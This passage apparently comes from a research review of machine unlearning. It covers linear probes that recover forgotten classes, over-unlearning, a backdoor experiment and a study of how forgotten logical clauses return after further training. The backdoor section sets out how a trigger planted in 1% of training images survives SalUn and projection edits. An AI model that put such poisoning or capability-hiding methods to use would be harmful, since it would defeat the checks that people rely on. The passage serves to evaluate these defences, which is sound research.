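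Results can also reverse between datasets. On CIFAR-10, a method based on the Fisher matrix left 23.9% recoverable from five images, less than retraining did. On CIFAR-100, with ten forgotten classes, the figure was 96.7%, compared with 44.6% for the retrained network.

### What retraining leaves recognisable

The high scores of retrained networks are also a problem for anyone who wants a class to become unrecognisable. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) give the example of a company that sells access to the features of its face recognition network. Even after the company deletes a customer's photographs and retrains the network, a buyer with other photographs of that person can use the features to train a new classifier that recognises the person.

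In tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a linear probe on the retrained network recognised 75.5% of images from the forgotten classes, which that network had never been trained on. On a randomly initialised network the probe recognised 4.6%, so most of the 75.5% came from the retrained network's features. After retraining, the probe recognised more images from the forgotten classes when the original network had been more accurate on the other classes.

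Averaged over 21 settings, the probe recognised 80.1% of forgotten-class images before retraining and 78.4% after. This average understates the effect of retraining, because 12 of the settings used frozen pretrained layers, where retraining changed only the last layer and left the features the same.

Cai and colleagues conclude that removing the influence of a class's data and making the class unrecognisable are separate goals, and that retraining achieves only the first. To make a class unrecognisable, they leave the network unchanged and alter the features it releases. Their method moves the features of each forgotten image to where those of a retained class lie, matching their average and spread. In the version that stores statistics for each class, a linear probe recognised 0.04% of forgotten images and a small neural network recognised 0.09%.

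A comparison with LEACE, an earlier method that removes linear traces of a class, shows why the type of probe matters. After LEACE, a linear probe recognised 22.8% of the forgotten images, but a neural network probe recognised 71.0%. Neither method changes the weights, so anyone who obtains the network still has everything it learned.

### Erasing more than retraining would

Some edits leave less of a class than retraining does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this over-unlearning. (Ha and colleagues use the same word for damage to retained examples that resemble the forgotten class.)

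The projection edit in the digit experiment is one example. It finds the directions in which the forgotten class's activations differ most from the others, relative to the normal spread of the retained data, and deletes those directions from one layer. If π is the share of examples in the forget set and δ is the remaining distance between the two groups' averages, measured in units of that spread, a linear probe of the edited layer can reach at most

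R² = πδ² / (1 + πδ²).

When the edit makes the averages equal, a linear probe does not detect the forgotten class, but this is guaranteed only at the edited layer. In the digit experiment, the probe's R² was 0.014 at that layer and 0.46 one layer later.

A linear formula can fail to separate a forgotten class from the retained ones even when the next layer can still do so. Suppose one activation is 0 for every retained image, and either 1 or −1, equally often, for images of the forgotten class. Both groups average 0, so a linear formula can't separate them. But if the next layer has one neuron that passes on positive values and another that passes on negative values with the sign reversed, the sum of their outputs is 1 for the forgotten class and 0 for the rest.

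The projection edit and training on wrong labels had opposite effects when used to make ResNet-18 forget the cats in CIFAR-10. A new last layer recognised 85.1% of cats in the original network and 65.8% in retrained ones (range 64.6% to 67.2%). It recognised none after the projection edit, but 87.6% after simplified SalUn, which was more than in the original. Random labels had also slightly raised this score for the digit 3. One possible reason is that a network has to recognise cats to treat them differently from everything else, so training on wrong labels can sharpen the boundary around the class.

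Over-unlearning is a fault if the network should look as though it never saw the data, because a probe score far below the retrained range reveals the deletion. If the goal is instead that nobody can recognise the class again, a low score is desirable. Ha and colleagues pursue this goal by penalising the average similarity between the activations of forgotten images, which scatters the activations. Accuracy with five averaged images then fell to 0.24%, compared with 58.7% after retraining.

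Gao and colleagues also count scores below retraining as an improvement. Their remedy fixes each row of the last layer to its class's average activations. It did not work with random labels on CIFAR-10, where the network still classified 80.7% of the forgotten class correctly and a new last layer recognised 85.7%. With UNSIR, the figures were 12.9% and 31.2%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 91.8%.

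A method can also leave too much information about the forgotten data in one respect and too little in another. When simplified SalUn was used to forget randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images instead of a class, it made the network much less confident in their correct labels than retraining did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the two networks' confidence, adjusted for how hard each image was. When one randomly chosen forgotten image was scored by the SalUn network and another by a retrained network, the SalUn score was higher only 5–7% of the time. If the networks did not differ, it would be higher 50% of the time.

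### A backdoor that survives in the hidden layers

A backdoor makes a useful test because its presence is easy to measure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding a trigger to 1% of the images and relabelling them as one chosen class. The trigger was a small white patch, a faint noise image blended into the picture, or a slight warp.

The defender knew about only 10% of the poisoned images, so retraining without that 10% left the trigger in place. The right comparison here is a network trained without any poisoned images. The table shows how often the trigger worked on each network.

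| Network | Patch (%) | Blended noise (%) | Warp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6 | 99.9 | 77.1 |
| Retrained without the known poisoned images | 94.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 |
| SalUn, simplified | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| SalUn with a new last layer | 95.0 | 99.9 | 79.4 |
| Clean network with a new last layer | 1.5 | 57.5 | 2.4 |

With a new last layer, all three triggers returned after SalUn, but not all of that recovery is evidence of hidden information. The new layer was trained on all the poisoned images, so it could also learn a trigger afresh if the hidden layer responded to it. With a new last layer, the blended-noise trigger worked 57.5% of the time even in the clean network, so the 99.9% after SalUn is weaker evidence than it seems. For the patch and the warp, nearly all of the recovery must have come from information that SalUn had not removed.

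A relearning test gave a different result. The researchers trained each network further on batches of 120 clean and 8 poisoned images. After five steps, the patch worked on the SalUn network 87% of the time and on the clean network 4% of the time. The blended noise worked 50% of the time on the SalUn network and 88% on the clean one, and the warp worked 6% and 8% of the time. These five-step results suggest that SalUn had removed the blended noise and the warp, but the probe shows that its hidden layer still carried the warp. After 100 steps, the warp worked on the SalUn network 63% of the time and on the clean network 28%. As with Thaler's inverted target, a network can relearn an association slowly at first even though it still holds it.

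The projection edit had the opposite weakness. Applied at the last layer, it left the trigger intact in the activations just before the edit. A single training step restored the attack's success rate to 97% for the patch, 100% for the noise and 76% for the warp, while the clean network stayed at 1–2%.

### Why unrelated training can restore what was forgotten

Probes show that information remains but not how later training makes it usable again. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied how this happens in two-layer networks small enough for a person to read the weights. Each network learned a logical formula, which typically had 16 inputs and four clauses. Each clause was true only when four particular inputs were on, and the network had to answer "yes" if at least one clause was true.

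The trained weights show the clauses directly. "Positive" neurons have large weights from the inputs of the clauses they detect, and "negative" neurons suppress incorrect "yes" outputs. Forgetting a clause means the network no longer outputs "yes" when only that clause is true.

Kodama and colleagues compared three forgetting methods. Gradient ascent raised the error on the target clause. Task-vector subtraction trained a copy of the network to strengthen the clause, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original's weights. Distillation trained a student network with random starting weights to copy the original, using only data without the target clause. The team then trained each network for up to 60 steps and counted the clause as recovered when the network detected it at least 80% of the time.

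| Method | Distance from original weights (positive / negative neurons) | Median steps to recovery, training on the clause | Median steps to recovery, training on other clauses | Runs not recovered by training on other clauses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 / 0.002 | 7 | 37 | 54 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 0.004 / 0.017 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Distillation | 1.013 / 0.989 | 17 | – | 100 |

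The distance is 0 when the weights have the same pattern and about 1 when the patterns are unrelated. Gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction had barely changed the weights, and training on other clauses often brought the target clause back. This never happened with the distilled student, which did not reach 80% in 60 steps even when the training data included the target clause. The student started from random weights and had not trained on the clause before this test, so it is close to a retrained reference. By that standard, the other two methods had only hidden the clause.

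Recovery became easier when the clauses shared some inputs. Training on other clauses then restored the target in 83% of runs after gradient ascent and in every run after task-vector subtraction. The student recovered in 6% of runs, just before the limit.

A clause can disappear from a network's outputs while remaining in its weights. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 from each of its four inputs, and the network answers "yes" when the neuron's total exceeds 3.5. Reducing each weight to 0.85 lowers the total from all four inputs to 3.4, so the network no longer detects the clause. The pattern of the weights is unchanged, and the distance in the table would be 0. If the other clauses use the same threshold and training on them lowers it to 3.3, the network detects the forgotten clause again.

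Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for the recovery. Later training might change the weights at random until the clause reappeared, or it might reverse the change that had suppressed it. They measured what fraction of the later change lay along the same line as the earlier one. For clauses with four inputs, a random change would average about 0.4. After task-vector subtraction, the fractions for training on other clauses were between 0.96 and 1.00. After gradient ascent, they were also close to 1 for the target clause, though sometimes lower for the others.

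This makes random shaking an unlikely explanation. However, the measure doesn't distinguish backward from forward movement of the weights along the line. A high fraction could also arise because training changes the weights of a clause's inputs by similar amounts. The return of the clause itself is better evidence that the change was reversed.

None of the three methods trains on noise or corrupted targets, so these results are only indirect evidence about methods that do. They suggest that forgetting is fragile when a method starts from the old weights and stops once the outputs have changed. Random labels and RMU both work this way. Language models that recovered forgotten facts while training on other facts fit the same pattern. The distilled student's resistance also supports the idea behind UNDO, which damages the old weights before copying the suppressed outputs.

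Researchers could test noise directly on the same small networks. They could train a network on random answers whenever only the target clause is true, then check whether the positive neurons still have large weights from the clause's four inputs. Because the network is so simple, the weights would show whether the noise had removed the clause itself or only its effect on the output.
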